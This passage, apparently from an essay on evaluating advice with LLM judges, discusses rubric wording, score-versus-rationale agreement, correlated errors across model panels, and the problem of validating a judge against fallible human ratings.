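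The experiment also shows how much a rubric's wording matters. People had given one story a 2 out of 5 for complexity. Claude gave it a 1 and DeepSeek a 3 under the original rubric, but both gave it a 2 under the new one. The paper on LLM juries mentions a mental-health study in which LLM judges hardly agreed with people, perhaps because it used a 10-point scale and very broad criteria. A prompt such as "Rate this advice for wisdom from 1 to 10" would have both problems.

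A matching score is weak evidence of matching reasons. Someone who guessed at random 16 times on a 5-point scale would have a 97 per cent chance of matching the human score at least once. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared reasons directly, using 30 emails by American students of Chinese. GPT-4o's scores agreed with those of two human raters (weighted kappas of 0.86 and 0.90) about as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.87). Yet the models' explanations were no closer to a human rater's when the scores matched than when they differed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when the scores were identical and 0.62 when they were a point apart. A judge may give Answer A the right score for the wrong reason, though the study is small and similar wording is a crude measure of similar reasoning.

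For three of their five collections, Zhang, Gao and colleagues also discarded texts on which human raters disagreed strongly. This makes the remaining human ratings more consistent, but it removes many of the hard cases that a judge of advice would most need to be tested on.

### Panels of different models

An LLM jury is less useful when its members make the same errors. In the story-engagement task, four models from different companies agreed closely with one another (an ICC of 0.88) but poorly with people (a tau of 0.30). The new rubric lowered the models' agreement with one another to 0.81 and raised their agreement with people to 0.38. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest that the old rubric had given the models a common bias, which made them look reliable.

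The psychological-depth study found the same pattern. All five versions of the judge favoured the reasoning models, in 78 to 96 per cent of comparisons, although three of the five used the same Llama model and so were hardly independent. Badawi and colleagues' judges came from three companies, but their average empathy score would still be about 0.69 points above the experts'. If judges' errors correlate at 0.8, averaging the scores of five judges would still leave 84 per cent of a single judge's error variance.

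A panel of models helps with errors that differ between models. If each judge rates its own company's chatbot too highly, using judges from several companies partly cancels out the bias. Their disagreements also show which answers people should check first.

Researchers can measure how much a second judge adds by giving both judges the same advice with planted faults. Suppose each judge misses 20 per cent of the faults. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 4 per cent of the faults. If both miss 16 per cent, the second judge makes mostly the same errors as the first and adds little, even if a different company made it. A human rater who spots different faults would be a better addition, even if the human missed more faults overall.

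### The dilemma of validation

When researchers validate a judge against human ratings, they reward it for copying people's mistakes. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers, choose the wiser one in 70, and are misled by length or flattery in the other 30. A perfect judge would agree with them only 70 times. A judge that agreed 85 times would score higher, but only by repeating at least 15 of their mistakes.

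Measuring how often a language model agrees with human raters can't prove that it judges advice more wisely than they do. A wiser judge would be better only where it disagreed with them, and bad judges disagree with them too. Badawi and colleagues recognise part of the problem and treat the experts' ratings as a baseline rather than the truth. Using a better judge to check the first doesn't solve it, because researchers would still need a wise rater to certify the second.

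Researchers can partly test whether a language model judges advice better than people do by adding faults or padding to copies of an answer. If people prefer a padded copy and the model rates the original higher, the model has judged that pair better than they have.

Researchers can also examine where people and the judge disagree. They could show new experts the reasons for both verdicts, without saying which came from the model, and ask them to check each claim rather than pick the more convincing argument. For example, the judge might have marked Answer A down because a nanny's contract may require several weeks' notice. If a lawyer confirms this, the people who missed the point were wrong.

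Some disagreements can't be settled this way. If the judge gives the children's needs more weight than Joyce's independence, nobody can check whether that is right by looking at a contract or planting a fault. Experts who come to agree with the judge don't settle it either, because they may have been persuaded without the judge being right.
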